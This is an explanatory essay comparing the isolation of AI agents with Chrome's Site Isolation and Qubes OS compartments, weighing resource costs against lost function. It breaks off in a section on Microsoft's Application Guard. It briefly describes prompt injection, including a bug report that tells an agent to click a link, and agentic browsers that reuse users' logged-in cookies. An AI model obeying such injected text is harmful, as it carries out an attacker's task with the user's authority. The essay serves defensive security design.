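# How isolating AI agents compares with isolating websites and desktop programs

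## The two precedents and the question they raise

Isolation, in computer security, is a technical boundary that limits what a program can read, change or contact, whatever the program tries to do. It has succeeded in Google's Chrome browser, which since 2018 has by default kept documents from different websites in separate processes on desktop computers. The main drawback of this architecture, called Site Isolation, is that it uses some extra memory. Isolation has been less successful in Qubes OS, a desktop operating system that divides one computer into sealed virtual machines. Qubes users lose functions they wanted, and the system has stayed niche.

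AI agents raise the problem again. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a mail account. A University of Washington news item on browsers with built-in agents describes a typical case in which a user asks for help with a vacation, and the agent researches routes and restaurants, makes reservations and adds events to the user's calendar.

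Several engineers want to isolate AI agents the way browsers isolate websites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that Chrome's security team is extending two old boundaries, Site Isolation and the same-origin policy, to the agent Google has built into the browser. The same-origin policy stops content from one web origin from reading or changing content from another. A month later, the security company Trail of Bits made a similar proposal after breaking into several agentic browsers. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* recommends an extended same-origin policy for agents as one of the remedies that it says would secure them "without sacrificing power and convenience".

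Some Qubes OS users have applied the other precedent, the isolation of desktop programs, to agents. *A Reasonably Secure Agentic System*, a post on the Qubes forum, starts from the premise that agents "require deep system access to be useful", but that giving a language model direct access to a terminal violates basic security hygiene. Its author thinks compartments can reconcile the need for access with security. Schose (2026) agrees in *Autonomous AI agents inside a Qubes-isolated sandbox*, and has built and tested a larger system on the same idea. Both are projects of individual users and don't state the Qubes project's position.

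Everyone cited here favours isolation, but they disagree about, or leave open, how much of the agent's usefulness survives it. Parker grants that agents by their nature must work across websites, and that the right balance is hard to find on the first attempt. Trail of Bits grants that running an agent's tools in a wholly separate browser would remove much of the convenience that attracts people to agentic browsers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven agentic browsers in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* and found that the most restrictive designs severely limit what the agent can do, while the least restrictive undermine decades of work on browser security. They ask how an agent could have rich functions without that damage, and do not claim to have the answer. An optimist will reply that browser engineers have solved a problem of this kind before. A pessimist will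 reply that an agent is useful because of the very data and powers that isolation withholds, so no amount of engineering removes the trade-off.

### The parts of an isolated agent

Authority is the power to act on something, for example through a logged-in session, a key or write access to a folder. Agents often get a lot of it without anyone deciding they should. Trail of Bits found that agentic browsers automatically reuse the user's cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise someone who has logged in. An agent that opens the user's mail site is therefore already logged in as the user.

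An agent's context is all the text and images the model has when it chooses its next step, including the user's request, the pages it has read and the results its tools have returned. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that data from one page can stay in the context after the agent has moved on to another site. If an agent handles a card number in a shop, the number may still be there when it fills in a form elsewhere. A browser, by contrast, tags every page with an origin, made up of the page's scheme, host name and port, and checks the tag before letting a script access anything. Even the encrypted and unencrypted versions of the same page count as two origins.

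An agent's instructions and the material it reads share one context, so the agent can confuse them. Prompt injection is text in that material that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to post a short reply under a software bug report, and the report contains an instruction to click a link. If the agent clicks, it is carrying out a task set by whoever wrote the report. Because the attacker doesn't need to break any browser code, engineers look for a boundary that holds even when the model fails.

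A compartment is one isolated unit, such as a website's process, a virtual machine or an account. According to Qubes OS's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, the reason for having several is that an attacker who takes over one does not thereby affect the rest. Data or a command that passes from one compartment to another is a cross-boundary flow, and the component that passes it along is a mediator. In the design from *A Reasonably Secure Agentic System*, the language model runs in a virtual machine with network access and no private data, while the user's mail and documents are in other machines. The mediator is a set of short scripts in the administrative part of the system, which accept a few named actions and refuse everything else. Schose's mediator allows a wider range of actions, but only among compartments that carry a tag the agent cannot change. The agent can create compartments,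 run commands in them and move files between them. A request about any other compartment gets the same "not found" response as a request about one that does not exist.

The idea of a mediator is much older than agents. Butler Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* describes a "guard" that decides whether the source of a request may perform an operation on an object. Designers separate the guard from the object to keep the guard simple. Without any mediator, the result is what Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calls complete isolation, in which no information or control can flow between compartments. The paper's glossary also defines confinement as letting a borrowed program have data while ensuring that it cannot release them. Confinement is closer to what an agent's owner wants, but it does not quite fit, because an agent that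 answers mail has to release some information, and it is hard to specify what it may release and to whom.

### Two kinds of cost

Isolation imposes a resource burden, which is the memory, time, computation and engineering work it requires. It also imposes a functional burden, which is what users can no longer do, or can do only with extra steps, because of the boundary. The two often occur together and are easy to confuse. Qubes OS's *How to organize your qubes* describes a fictional programmer, Alice, who likes to keep a separate compartment for each client or project but finds that running many at once becomes "cumbersome and memory-intensive". She sometimes puts several projects into one compartment when dividing them further no longer seems worth the trouble. More memory would solve the memory problem but would not make the compartments less cumbersome to use.

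The difference matters because cheaper memory and processor time, along with better engineering, can reduce a boundary's overhead but not the loss of function, which comes from the rule itself. A boundary that stops an agent from reading the user's files does so just as thoroughly on a computer ten times as fast. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the sealed container in which the company's chat service runs code. The container takes time to start, but even if it started instantly, the model would still have no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files.

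Writing about ordinary software, Lampson said that keeping everybody out gives the best security but also keeps you from using other people's information and services, which makes it impractical for all but a few applications. He also wrote that you can't simply isolate possibly hostile code that comes from elsewhere, "because you want it to work for you". That reason applies better to agents than to most of the programs he had in mind.

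Measurements of newer systems tend to capture added resource use more fully than lost function. Wang and colleagues built a mechanism that labels data by origin. When the agent is about to write data from one site into another, the mechanism pauses it until the user approves. Tasks took between 2.07% and 5.79% longer, a small increase in resource use. The approvals reduce function because a person has to stop, read and decide. Wang and colleagues found no significant loss of utility, but their utility scores measure how well the agent does its tasks and exclude the attention that confirmations require from the user.

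Engineers can still reduce the functionality lost to isolation by changing what the boundary lets through or what it replaces. Anthropic's coding agent at first asked its user for permission before every write, command or network access, and users approved about 93% of the requests, with less and less attention. The company then added a sandbox that lets the agent read files and write inside its workspace but blocks the network by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. The tighter boundary helped users by taking over work they had been doing badly by hand, although the sandboxed agent can still do less than an unrestricted one. Any figure for lost functionality therefore depends on which arrangement is used for comparison.

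### Counting flows

A simple accounting makes the comparison between websites, desktops and agents easier to carry out. It is this text's own device and comes from none of the works named here. Let N be the set of cross-boundary flows that a task needs, and P the set of flows that a boundary permits. Then

- N \ P, the flows in N that are not in P, is lost function;
- P \ N, the flows in P that are not in N, is needless exposure.

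Suppose a browser is logged in to a recipe site, a grocery shop, a mail service and a bank. Data could go from each of the four sites to any of the other three, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 possible flows. In Parker's example, an agent collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another, which needs only one of these flows. An unrestricted agent has all twelve in P, so it can do the job but also has eleven flows it doesn't need, including one from mail to the recipe site. A boundary that permits no flows removes the exposure but makes the job impossible. The best boundary would permit only the needed flow, but something has to identify that flow without being influenced by a page that an attacker may have written. Chrome uses a gating function that is not exposed to untrusted web content to do this.

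The rule that Trail of Bits sketches would block this job, because the agent could not open the shop after reading the recipe. An agent with no web origin in its context may send requests anywhere, an agent with one origin may send them only to that origin, and an agent with several may send none, because nobody can tell which page influenced the model. Trail of Bits presents the rule as one way an extension could work, and it does work for tasks that stay on a single site. Whether it preserves "power and convenience" depends on how many of the tasks people want done stay on one site.

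The sample request in *A Reasonably Secure Agentic System*, the Qubes example, asks the agent to open a video site in one virtual machine, draft an email in a second and research pelican biology in a third. Nothing needs to pass between the machines, so isolating them doesn't interfere with the request. If the email had to summarise the pelican research, text would have to move from the third machine to the second. The posted script can open an address, start a search or install a program, but none of these actions moves text between machines. A commenter on the post worries instead about exposure, because the design seems to treat reading as safe and only writing as dangerous, although reading a password file is not automatically safe.

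Lampson observed that too little access draws attention immediately because it stops people from getting their work done, while too much goes undetected until an audit or an obvious attack. P is therefore likely to grow over time, whatever its designers intended.

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) come close to half of this accounting in their survey, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*. They give each interface in an agent system a contract that states the permitted scope of trust, authority, capability and state, and they count a transfer as a violation only if it exceeds the contract. Their contract corresponds to P, and N adds whether the contract permits what the job requires.

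The accounting is crude because it gives every flow the same weight, although a leaked bank statement matters more than a leaked shopping list. It also treats N as known in advance, when an agent may find out halfway through a task that it needs another site. It is still good enough to state the claim that the comparison depends on, which is that N lay almost wholly inside P for websites before browser makers strengthened isolation, but does not for agents.

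The same-origin policy had long forbidden scripts to read other origins, so web developers had already built their sites around that restriction, with explicit permissions where two sites had to cooperate. Users moved much of the remaining data between sites themselves. Someone who copies an address from an email and pastes it into a shop's order form moves data across origins, but Wang and colleagues note that this never violated the same-origin policy, because the user performs the transfer and knows about it. When an agent takes over the copying, data that used to pass through a person, beyond the policy's reach, passes through software instead, and the transfer has to be either permitted or blocked.

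The first half is wrong if Site Isolation broke a lot that websites relied on. The second half is wrong if most of what people want from agents stays within one compartment, or if a mediator can permit the flows each task needs and very little else.

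## Why Site Isolation cost memory and not features

Site Isolation broke very little that websites relied on, mainly because it enforced a rule they already followed. The fullest account is *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019), by three Google engineers who worked on the project. They were evaluating their own product, but they give enough detail to show its overhead and which protections they gave up to keep websites working.

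### The mechanism

Chrome already divided web pages among several renderer processes, the sandboxed programs that turn a page's code into what appears on the screen. But one renderer process could still hold documents from different sites, and Chrome relied on code inside that process to apply the same-origin policy between them. An attacker who found a flaw in that code could read data from other sites. Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs of roughly this kind reported for Chrome from 2014 to 2018. Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time, made the problem more urgent because it can let a script read data elsewhere in its own process even when the browser has no bug.

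Site Isolation did not change the policy, but it moved much of the enforcement out of the renderer. Chrome's privileged browser process coordinates the renderers and controls their access to cookies and saved passwords. It now locks each renderer process to one site and switches a tab to a different renderer process when the tab moves to another site.

Embedded frames took the most work. Suppose a shop's page contains a payment company's form in a frame. The form is a separate document, and it used to run in the shop's process. It now runs in a process locked to the payment company, while the shop's process keeps only a placeholder. When the shop's script sends the form a message, the placeholder passes it to the browser process, which delivers it to the form. The shop's programmers normally don't have to change anything.

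Separating documents is not enough, because a page can also request files from other sites. A malicious page could name a bank's data file as the source of an image. No image would appear, but the file's contents would be in the malicious page's process, where a Spectre attack could read them. Chrome therefore filters responses before they reach that process. It tries to withhold other sites' HTML, XML and JSON, the formats that usually carry documents and data, unless the other site has allowed the request. It still lets through scripts, style sheets, images and media.

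The browser process also checks each renderer's requests. An attacker who controls a renderer might pass it off as the bank's and request the bank's cookies. Since the browser process keeps its own record of which site it locked that renderer to, it can refuse the request and shut the renderer down.

Site Isolation hardly changed P, the set of permitted flows, for a page that behaved normally. It removed flows that were available only after an attacker had compromised the renderer or exploited the processor. Few legitimate websites needed those flows, so N \ P, the lost function, stayed close to empty.

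### What it cost to run and to build

Reis and colleagues measured Site Isolation's resource overhead for two weeks from 1 October 2018. They compared equal-sized test and control groups drawn from people who ran Chrome on Windows desktops and laptops and had usage reporting switched on.

| Measure | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 | +43.5% |
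| Total browser memory, 25th percentile | 353 MB | 398 MB | +12.6% |
| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB | +8.6% |
| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms | +2.25% |
| The same after pressing back or forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms | +28.3% |

Site Isolation increased memory use by 9 to 13%, far less than it increased the number of processes, because it mostly divides existing work among smaller processes. The median renderer process shrank from 87.2 MB to 42.3 MB. Chrome also lets frames from the same site share a process across tabs. Users at the 99th percentile had about 53 renderer processes, but could have had up to 80 if every instance of a site had its own process.

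With Site Isolation, the share of page changes that crossed a process boundary rose from 5.73% to 56.0%, yet pages first showed content at most 2.25% later. Chrome avoids most of the delay by starting the new process while it waits for the network and by keeping a spare process ready. Going back or forward slows down more because the page often comes from a local cache, which leaves little waiting time during which Chrome can start a process. The largest relative slowdown there was 28.3%, or 50 milliseconds.

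These results depend on how people browse. When Reis and colleagues loaded single pages in an otherwise empty browser, one page that needed ten processes used 89% more memory. Anyone who had judged the design from that test alone would have greatly overestimated the extra memory it used for ordinary users with several tabs open.

Site Isolation took five years to build, and around 350 contributors added or changed about 450,000 lines of code in 9,000 files. Google had to do this work only once, and neither users nor most web developers had to do anything.

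There is less evidence on whether Site Isolation broke features than on its effects on memory and speed. Reis and colleagues monitored bug reports for several months, received around 20 about faults in the implementation and fixed most of them. None was serious enough to justify turning Site Isolation off. People don't report every problem, but there is also some indirect evidence from the field experiment that little broke. The number of pages people loaded did not differ significantly between the groups with and without Site Isolation, which would be surprising if it had broken much of the web.

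### The protections Google gave up

Site Isolation separates sites, which are broader than the origins that the same-origin policy distinguishes. For example, `https://bar.foo.example.com:8000` and `https://example.com` are different origins, but both belong to the site `https://example.com`, so their documents may share a process. Reis and colleagues chose sites because in up to 13.4% of page loads, the page changes its origin while running. It does this by setting the `document.domain` property, which lets pages on different subdomains of one site work together. If Chrome had locked each process to one origin, it would have broken pages that depend on this. Because Chrome uses sites instead, an attacker who takes over a process may be able to read data from other subdomains of the same site.

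The response filter involved a similar choice. Many servers label their files wrongly, and a script that other sites legitimately use may be labelled as HTML. Chrome therefore reads the beginning of a response and blocks it only if the contents match the label. If it can't tell, it usually lets the response through. This filter blocks less than 1% of responses, and most of those blocks don't affect the website. A filter that relied on the labels alone would have blocked 20%. But some sensitive data that a stricter filter would stop still reaches the wrong process. Site owners can prevent some of this by sending a header that makes Chrome trust their labels.

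Google also left images and media from other sites in the page's own process, because moving them out would have added a lot of complexity. Reis and colleagues report 14 bugs that let attackers steal such files.

Without these concessions, earlier research browsers were less compatible with existing pages. Gazelle, OP2 and IBOS also put web content in separate operating-system processes, but they separated it by origin, which cannot support pages that change `document.domain`. OP2 and IBOS also inspected responses in a way that, according to Reis and colleagues, would block many legitimate scripts. Site Isolation therefore preserved most features because of Google's choices about what to separate and which responses to block, as well as its decision to use processes.

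A few pages did lose behaviour they relied on. Previously, if a page resized an embedded frame and then sent it a message, the frame already had its new size when the message arrived. With the two documents in different processes, the message may arrive first. The HTML standard had never guaranteed the old order, so Google advised the affected developers how to adapt. The *Site Isolation* status page of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, also notes that code meant to run when a page closes may not always run when the user closes the tab.

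Google has partly withdrawn one concession as the web has changed. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, the browser now ignores changes to `document.domain` by default, and a site that still needs them has to send an opt-out header. However, desktop Chrome still uses the site as its standard boundary.

### Features that had to be rebuilt

Find-in-page used to be simple, because one process held every frame of a page and could search them in turn. Once frames from different sites were in different processes, no renderer had access to the whole page. Google rebuilt the feature so that the browser process has each renderer search its own frames, then combines the results. The feature must not leak to one site whether another site's frame contained a match, and it must handle frames that have crashed or stopped responding.

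Printing, screen readers, spellcheck, zoom and drag and drop also needed changes. Reis and colleagues list about thirty affected features and call the list incomplete. Google could restore the features that cover a whole page without opening new data flows between sites, because the combined result goes only to the user, who may see everything. An agentic browser often has to pass what it read on one site to another, so it can't use the same solution unchanged.

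Site Isolation also let Chrome restore a feature that browsers had removed. Spectre attacks commonly rely on precise timing. After the attacks became public, browser makers made their clocks less precise and disabled SharedArrayBuffer, which lets several threads of a web application share memory but can also serve as a precise clock. This disrupted applications such as AutoCAD, a design program. Browser makers also changed how they compile scripts, which slowed certain workloads by up to 15%. Reis and colleagues considered both defences incomplete. Once Site Isolation put other sites' documents out of reach in separate processes, Chrome restored SharedArrayBuffer and precise timers and removed the compiler defences.

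This was a gain only over the months just before, since users had all of this before Spectre, and it was partly temporary. According to Chromium's current documentation, a page must now opt in to use SharedArrayBuffer, and all content from other origins must opt in to sharing a process with the page. One reason is that some browsers cannot put embedded frames in separate processes. Another is that files such as images and scripts from other sites can still end up in the page's process, a gap Google had left open for compatibility.

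### The rollout, and phones in 2026

Google introduced Site Isolation in stages, starting where it could break the least. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* gives Chrome 56 as the first version to run embedded frames in separate processes, and only to keep web content apart from browser extensions. That affected about 1% of page loads. From Chrome 63, companies could isolate sites of their choice, and their administrators and other early users reported at least 24 problems. At each stage, Google first enabled the change for a small percentage of users and compared their browsers with the rest. *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (Reis, 2018) announced in July 2018 that Chrome 67 had enabled Site Isolation by default on desktops, after fixes to many known issues made this practical. That version defended against Spectre, but the defences against an attacker in full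 control of a renderer came only with Chrome 77.

Chrome 77 also brought partial isolation to Android phones with at least 2 GB of memory. Phones have less memory, and Android discards unused processes, which leaves fewer for sites to share. Chrome therefore isolated only the sites where users entered a password, which added about 3 to 5% to total memory use, according to Chromium's blog. It has since begun using other signs that a site holds personal data to decide which sites to isolate, such as a user logging in through another company's account. Google still cites memory as its reason for not isolating every site on Android, although Chrome isolates every site for people who turn on Google's Advanced Protection setting on phones with at least 4 GB. Chrome has no Site Isolation on Android phones with less than 2 GB or on iPhones, where it uses Apple's browser engine, WebKit.

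Firefox has isolated sites on desktops since 2021. In January 2026, Mozilla's *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2026) announced the same safeguards for phones. According to an answer on Mozilla Support's *Site-isolation on Android*, the phone version covered only sites classed as "high value", and Mozilla turned it off in version 147.0.2 because of bugs. Later that year, Mozilla employee owlish wrote in *Fission goes live on Android* that isolation was off in the standard release, partly on in the Nightly test version, and available to volunteers as an experiment. Mozilla wanted feedback on memory, battery use, crashes and missing entries in the browsing history. History is difficult for any isolated browser because going back one step can involve documents from several sites, as well as half-filled forms that other sites must not be able to read. One volunteer complained of a slower browser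 and a drained battery, which is only a single report but is consistent with Google's caution about phones.

Safari is further behind. In *Slap and Flop*, Open Web Advocacy, a campaign group that opposes Apple's restrictions on other browser engines, says that Safari separates some processes but lacks full site isolation. WebKit's records show that work on it is under way. In June 2026, Jenner (2026), in *[Site Isolation] Update all bots to use `--site-isolation-enabled-by-default`*, described a test setting that simulates having Site Isolation on by default, which suggests that it was not yet the default. An earlier change, which Nham (2025) reported in *Add preference for always isolating some sites when shared process site isolation*, lets WebKit give chosen sites their own processes while others share one. Chrome on Android similarly gives only some sites their own processes.

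Site Isolation's extra memory use still matters on devices where memory is scarce. On phones, Google responded by isolating fewer sites rather than asking websites to give up features so that it could isolate more.

### Four conditions for a low function cost

Four conditions seem to explain why isolating websites broke so few features. Websites already complied with the policy, their addresses showed which compartment each document belonged in, documents needed only a few limited ways to communicate with each other, and the mediator did not have to follow instructions in the content it handled. Reis and colleagues do not list these conditions, but readers can test each one against their paper.

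Developers had long built their sites to follow the same-origin policy. The best evidence that this mattered comes from the exceptions, which relied on looser separation: pages that changed `document.domain`, servers that mislabelled scripts, and pages that relied on immediate resizing. Google weakened the boundary to accommodate the first two, and a few pages of the third kind broke. If such exceptions had been common, Google would have had to either weaken the boundary much further or break many more pages.

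*Addresses determined the compartments.* The browser process can usually work out from a document's address which site it belongs to, so users never have to sort pages into compartments. Some cases need special rules. A blank page has no site, so it takes the site of the page that opened it, and Chrome treats all files on the user's disk as one compartment. Mistakes in such cases can be serious. Google fixed a bug in which an attacker could get into the same process as a victim's site because Chrome mishandled an unusual type of address. Still, the rule needs no human judgement, and Reis and colleagues contrast it with proposals that disable risky features until a user or a third party declares them safe for a particular site. Even on Android, where Chrome has to decide which sites to protect, it infers this from events such as logging in.

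*Documents needed only a few narrow channels between them.* A document can send a message to a document from another site, move the keyboard focus to it, navigate it to a new address or close a window it opened. None of these lets it read the other document's contents. Most also didn't require an immediate answer, so Google could route them through the browser process without changing how most pages worked. Narrow channels were not enough for images, scripts and style sheets, which pages constantly load from other sites in large quantities. Google left that traffic in place and accepted the exposure.

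*The browser process did not have to follow instructions in the content it handled.* When a renderer requests cookies, the browser process decides based on the site it assigned to that renderer, regardless of how the page identifies itself. It can deliver a message between two sites without interpreting the text. The response filter does inspect content, but that content comes from the site the filter protects, so a misleading label mostly puts that site's own data at risk. A small exception is that, for some mouse clicks and touches, the browser process has to query the surrounding page's renderer to find out which frame lies under the pointer.

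Browser extensions were a larger exception. An extension could insert a script into a web page, and the script could then request data from any site the extension had permission to reach, often every site. These requests came from the page's own renderer process. If an attacker had taken over that process, Chrome couldn't distinguish the extension's requests from the attacker's, so it had to let both through the response filter. Google fixed this by requiring extensions to make such requests from a separate process of their own, which meant extension developers had to change their code.

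## What compartmentalized desktops cost their users

Desktop programs developed without anything like the same-origin policy. On a traditional desktop, any program the user starts can open all of that user's files and read the clipboard, and people came to rely on tools that do both. Files and programs also have no address showing which compartment they belong in. Qubes OS later added boundaries to this environment, so its users lost more than Chrome's users did. It is harder to establish whether those losses explain why so few people use it.

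### How Qubes OS works

Qubes OS runs on Xen, a hypervisor (a thin layer of software that lets several virtual machines share one computer). Each virtual machine, or qube, is for an activity such as work, banking or untrusted browsing, and programs inside one qube can share files as usual. Qubes OS's developers expect a typical user to need about five qubes, and a likely target of attacks perhaps a dozen or more. All the windows appear on one desktop, and each has a coloured border that shows which qube it belongs to.

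One virtual machine, called Dom0, administers the others. Rutkowska (2014), the project's founder, explains in *Software compartmentalization vs. physical separation* that Dom0 has no network connection because whoever controls it controls everything else. The drivers for network cards and USB devices, which attackers can often reach from outside, run in their own qubes. An attacker who takes over the network qube can tamper with traffic, much as the owner of a hostile Wi-Fi network could, but can't read the files in the other qubes.

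Qubes can request services from each other through a mechanism named qrexec. Dom0 checks each request against a central policy that lists the permitted calls. Rutkowska describes her own arrangement for email. Her mail qube can contact only her mail server, and links she clicks open in a separate browsing qube. She opens doubtful attachments in a disposable qube, which exists for that one use, and keeps her confidential documents in another qube.

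### What users lose or do by hand

In a review for the Linux news site LWN, Brockmeier (2024), in *A modest update to Qubes OS*, found the system "more complex, and sometimes cumbersome" than an ordinary Linux desktop. His review and the project's own documentation describe a good deal of extra work:

| Task | What a Qubes user does | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Install a program | Installs it in the template that supplies the qube's system files, then restarts the qube | Brockmeier |
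| Open a USB drive | Passes the drive's partition from the USB qube to another qube and mounts it there | Qubes OS |
| Join a video call | Attaches the webcam and microphone to the qube that runs the call, then detaches them | Qubes OS |
| Log in with a stored password | Copies the password from an offline qube into the qube that runs the browser | Qubes OS |
| Run a game that needs a graphics card | Gives one qube sole use of a second graphics card | Qubes OS |

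Installing a program takes extra steps because many qubes share one read-only copy of the system files. This saves disk space and lets the user update all the qubes at once, but a program installed only in an individual qube disappears when that qube restarts.

The Qubes OS developers withheld graphics acceleration mainly for security. A qube draws its windows with the computer's main processor, and about 2,500 lines of code in Dom0 handle the display. In an earlier version of their FAQ, the developers wrote that games needing acceleration "won't fly", and called this "mostly a security decision" because sharing a graphics card among qubes would probably make the display system much more complex. In *Clarifications on GPU security*, Rutkowska (2013) suspected that ordinary systems shared graphics cards between programs insecurely, and hoped that manufacturers would help produce something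 better.

The current FAQ describes a way around the restriction but advises against it. The user needs a second card and has to accept that an attacker who takes over the qube can exploit any flaws in that card. The project now plans to let qubes share a card. According to a reply in the forum thread *I've checked the 4.3 and I'm not switching*, sharing will be opt-in, so users who don't want the added exposure can leave it off.

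Unlike Chrome users, Qubes OS users also have to decide which activity belongs in which qube. The Qubes OS guide to organising qubes tells newcomers that "there is no single correct answer" and offers fictional examples based partly on interviews with users. In one, an investor named Carol keeps a qube for each bank and investment firm. She starts to make one for each credit card too, but gives up because she has too many cards and her country protects cardholders well against fraud. Her decision is reasonable, but it requires some knowledge of fraud law and of what an attacker could do with each account.

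Another character, Bob, is a journalist whose colleague sets up his computer and tells him never to copy text or files from a less trusted qube to a more trusted one. To follow this rule, Bob has to know which of any two qubes deserves more trust, and Rutkowska doubts that people can usually tell. She rejects both the military practice of ranking material by secrecy and the division into work and personal, because most people's activities fall into many domains with no simple order of trust among them. For example, she asks whether work or personal life is more sensitive, and where banking would fit.

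### The loss of system-wide search

In a footnote to her 2014 paper, Rutkowska admits that Qubes users lose "one important functionality", the ability to search all their documents at once. Someone who wants every document that mentions a certain client often doesn't know which qubes to search. To find them all, a search would have to read every qube, including the offline ones where people keep their most sensitive files.

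Desktop search programs usually build a central index of the words in all the user's files. On Qubes OS, such an index would contain text from every compartment, so an attacker who got it would have much of what the boundaries were meant to protect.

The developers could instead build something like Chrome's find-in-page, with Dom0 sending the search term to each qube and combining the results. This would avoid a central copy of the text, but it would reveal the user's search to every qube. A compromised qube could return false results, or results designed to exploit a flaw in the program that displays them. The system would also have to start any qube that was switched off, or keep its index somewhere else. Each qube would need memory for its own indexing. Brockmeier reports that the project had already marked the indexing program GNOME Tracker for removal from one of its templates to save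 memory.

Rutkowska thought a search across qubes was possible but would take "some thought" to do properly, and she expected it in release 3 of Qubes OS. Qubes OS (2025) does not list it among the highlights of release 4.3. Compartments alone don't cause this loss, because, as with find-in-page, the developers could in principle restore the function without letting one qube read another's documents.

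### Good integration and Split GPG

Rutkowska thinks that such losses are exceptions and that good integration can make fine-grained compartments "almost unnoticeable". She points to the shared desktop, automatic sharing of memory among qubes and rules that open each link in a suitable qube. She writes that working with documents in several qubes is nearly as convenient as working with several folders or disks.

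Rutkowska was describing a system she had designed and set up for herself, so other people may find it harder. Ten years later, Brockmeier still found plenty of extra steps, although he praised the work on menus and settings. Both accounts can be true if the inconvenience depends on how often a user's work changes. Rutkowska could decide once that links from her mail should open in her browsing qube. Bob's work is also predictable, so his colleague's arrangement continues to suit him. A person who often tries new programs or connects new devices has to make new decisions each time, and rules written in advance can't cover them all.

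Rutkowska's best example of integration is Split GPG. GPG encrypts and signs messages. It normally runs in the same environment as the mail program, so an attacker who takes over the mail program can often steal the user's private GPG key as well. Rutkowska considered her mail program, Thunderbird, quite exposed because it processes network traffic and messages from strangers.

With Split GPG, she keeps the key in a separate qube, so her mail program can decrypt and sign messages without ever holding the key. The guide for new users recommends keeping that qube offline. When an encrypted message arrives, the mail program sends the encrypted text to the key's qube through qrexec, and dom0 checks that the policy allows the call. GPG then decrypts the text in the key's qube and returns the readable message. To sign a message, the mail program sends the text and gets back a signature.

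Mail needs only two small flows, one carrying text to the key and one carrying the result back. Sending the key to the mail program looked necessary only because ordinary mail programs work that way. That flow isn't part of N, the set of flows the task needs, so P, the set of permitted flows, can exclude it without any loss of function. GPG makes this easy because it performs a few fixed operations and doesn't have to understand the messages. Finding such a narrow substitute for editing a document would be much harder.

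Even with Split GPG, an attacker who compromises the mail program can read every message that comes back decrypted to the mail qube, and can request more operations as long as the policy permits them. Rutkowska says the user still has more control than with a smart card, which malware can use unnoticed once the card is plugged in and the malware has obtained its PIN. She encrypts her most sensitive documents in the document qube before sending them to the mail qube, so the readable text never reaches the mail program.

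### Why Qubes OS stayed niche

Qubes OS lacks some functions its users would otherwise have, and its user base has remained small, but there is little evidence that the missing functions are the reason.

In 2020 Qubes OS published the results of a survey of more than 2,100 people. Of these, 54% had the system installed and another 22% planned to install it. Many cited hardware compatibility as a reason for not using Qubes or for stopping. The published results don't include how many people gave each reason, so readers can't compare hardware problems with lost functions. Respondents chose to take part, and about 60% worked in information technology, so the survey probably missed people who quickly rejected Qubes because, for example, it couldn't run their games.

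Hardware compatibility is mostly a resource problem. The project says it has far too few people to test the many combinations of hardware and fix the bugs. With more money, it could make more laptops work without weakening isolation. But a user can't tell whether a camera fails because of a missing driver or because of isolation. In 2014, Rutkowska wrote that to use a USB camera in one qube, a user had to give that qube the entire USB controller, along with anything else attached to it. The guide now describes how to give a qube only the webcam, so at least some of what users had lost was never an unavoidable result of isolation.

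The number of users is only an estimate. Qubes OS puts it in the tens of thousands, while Brockmeier says that popular Linux systems such as Fedora and Ubuntu have millions. To arrive at its figure, the project counts the different IPv4 addresses (the numbers that identify connections on the internet) that contact its update servers each month. Many Qubes users connect through Tor, a network that hides their addresses, so Qubes OS's *Statistics* page gives a separate formula for them:

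Tor users = Tor requests × (ordinary users ÷ ordinary requests)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 ordinary addresses make 300,000 requests and Tor connections make another 100,000. The estimate would be 10,000 Tor users and 40,000 users in all, assuming that Tor users request updates as often as everyone else. The address count may be too low because people in one household share an address, or too high because one laptop uses several in a month. These errors are too small to close the gap with Fedora or Ubuntu, but we can't tell from the gap which of Qubes's disadvantages caused it.

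In the forum thread *Why hasn't "Qubes way" become standard?*, users mention the steep learning curve, the need for a lot of memory, poor support for Windows programs and the difficulty of running games. They also point out that most employees can't choose the system on their work computer, and that most people see little danger in their ordinary browsing. One participant had used Qubes for four years and still often came close to giving it up. Another, unman, replied that even people with no technical knowledge can work productively on Qubes if someone helps them install and configure it.

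A single missing function can keep some people from switching to a compartmentalized desktop. In the 2018 mailing-list discussion *How risky is GPU pass-through?*, someone asked on behalf of an acquaintance who would use Qubes only if a Windows qube could have a graphics card for games. The answer was that "Qubes OS is not an option for them." The user who started the later thread about release 4.3 couldn't switch to Qubes completely for the same reason. A handful of forum posts cannot show how many users are turned away like this.

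Qubes's small user base, compared with Chrome's, is also poor evidence of how much function its boundaries remove. Chrome's users got Site Isolation through an automatic update, but a prospective Qubes user has to find a suitable computer, replace its operating system and learn a new way of working. Even if Qubes had removed no functions, it would have reached far fewer people than the Chrome update. The documented losses, such as graphics acceleration and search, are better evidence.

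A forum member called adw argues that compartments have become standard, but where users don't notice them, such as in Chrome's tabs and iPhone apps. On this view, Qubes is niche because its compartments are whole operating systems, which most people would find hard to understand and use. Another member cites Bromium, a product now owned by HP, as an example of virtual machines that users don't see. Microsoft tried something similar in its own browser.

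### Microsoft's Application Guard

In September 2016, Microsoft (2016) introduced Windows Defender Application Guard for its Edge browser. A company's administrators listed the sites they trusted, and Edge opened other sites in a virtual machine. Employees didn't have to sort sites into compartments or start the virtual machine themselves. According to Microsoft's *Application Guard testing scenarios*, the virtual machine should start without a noticeable delay after the first time.

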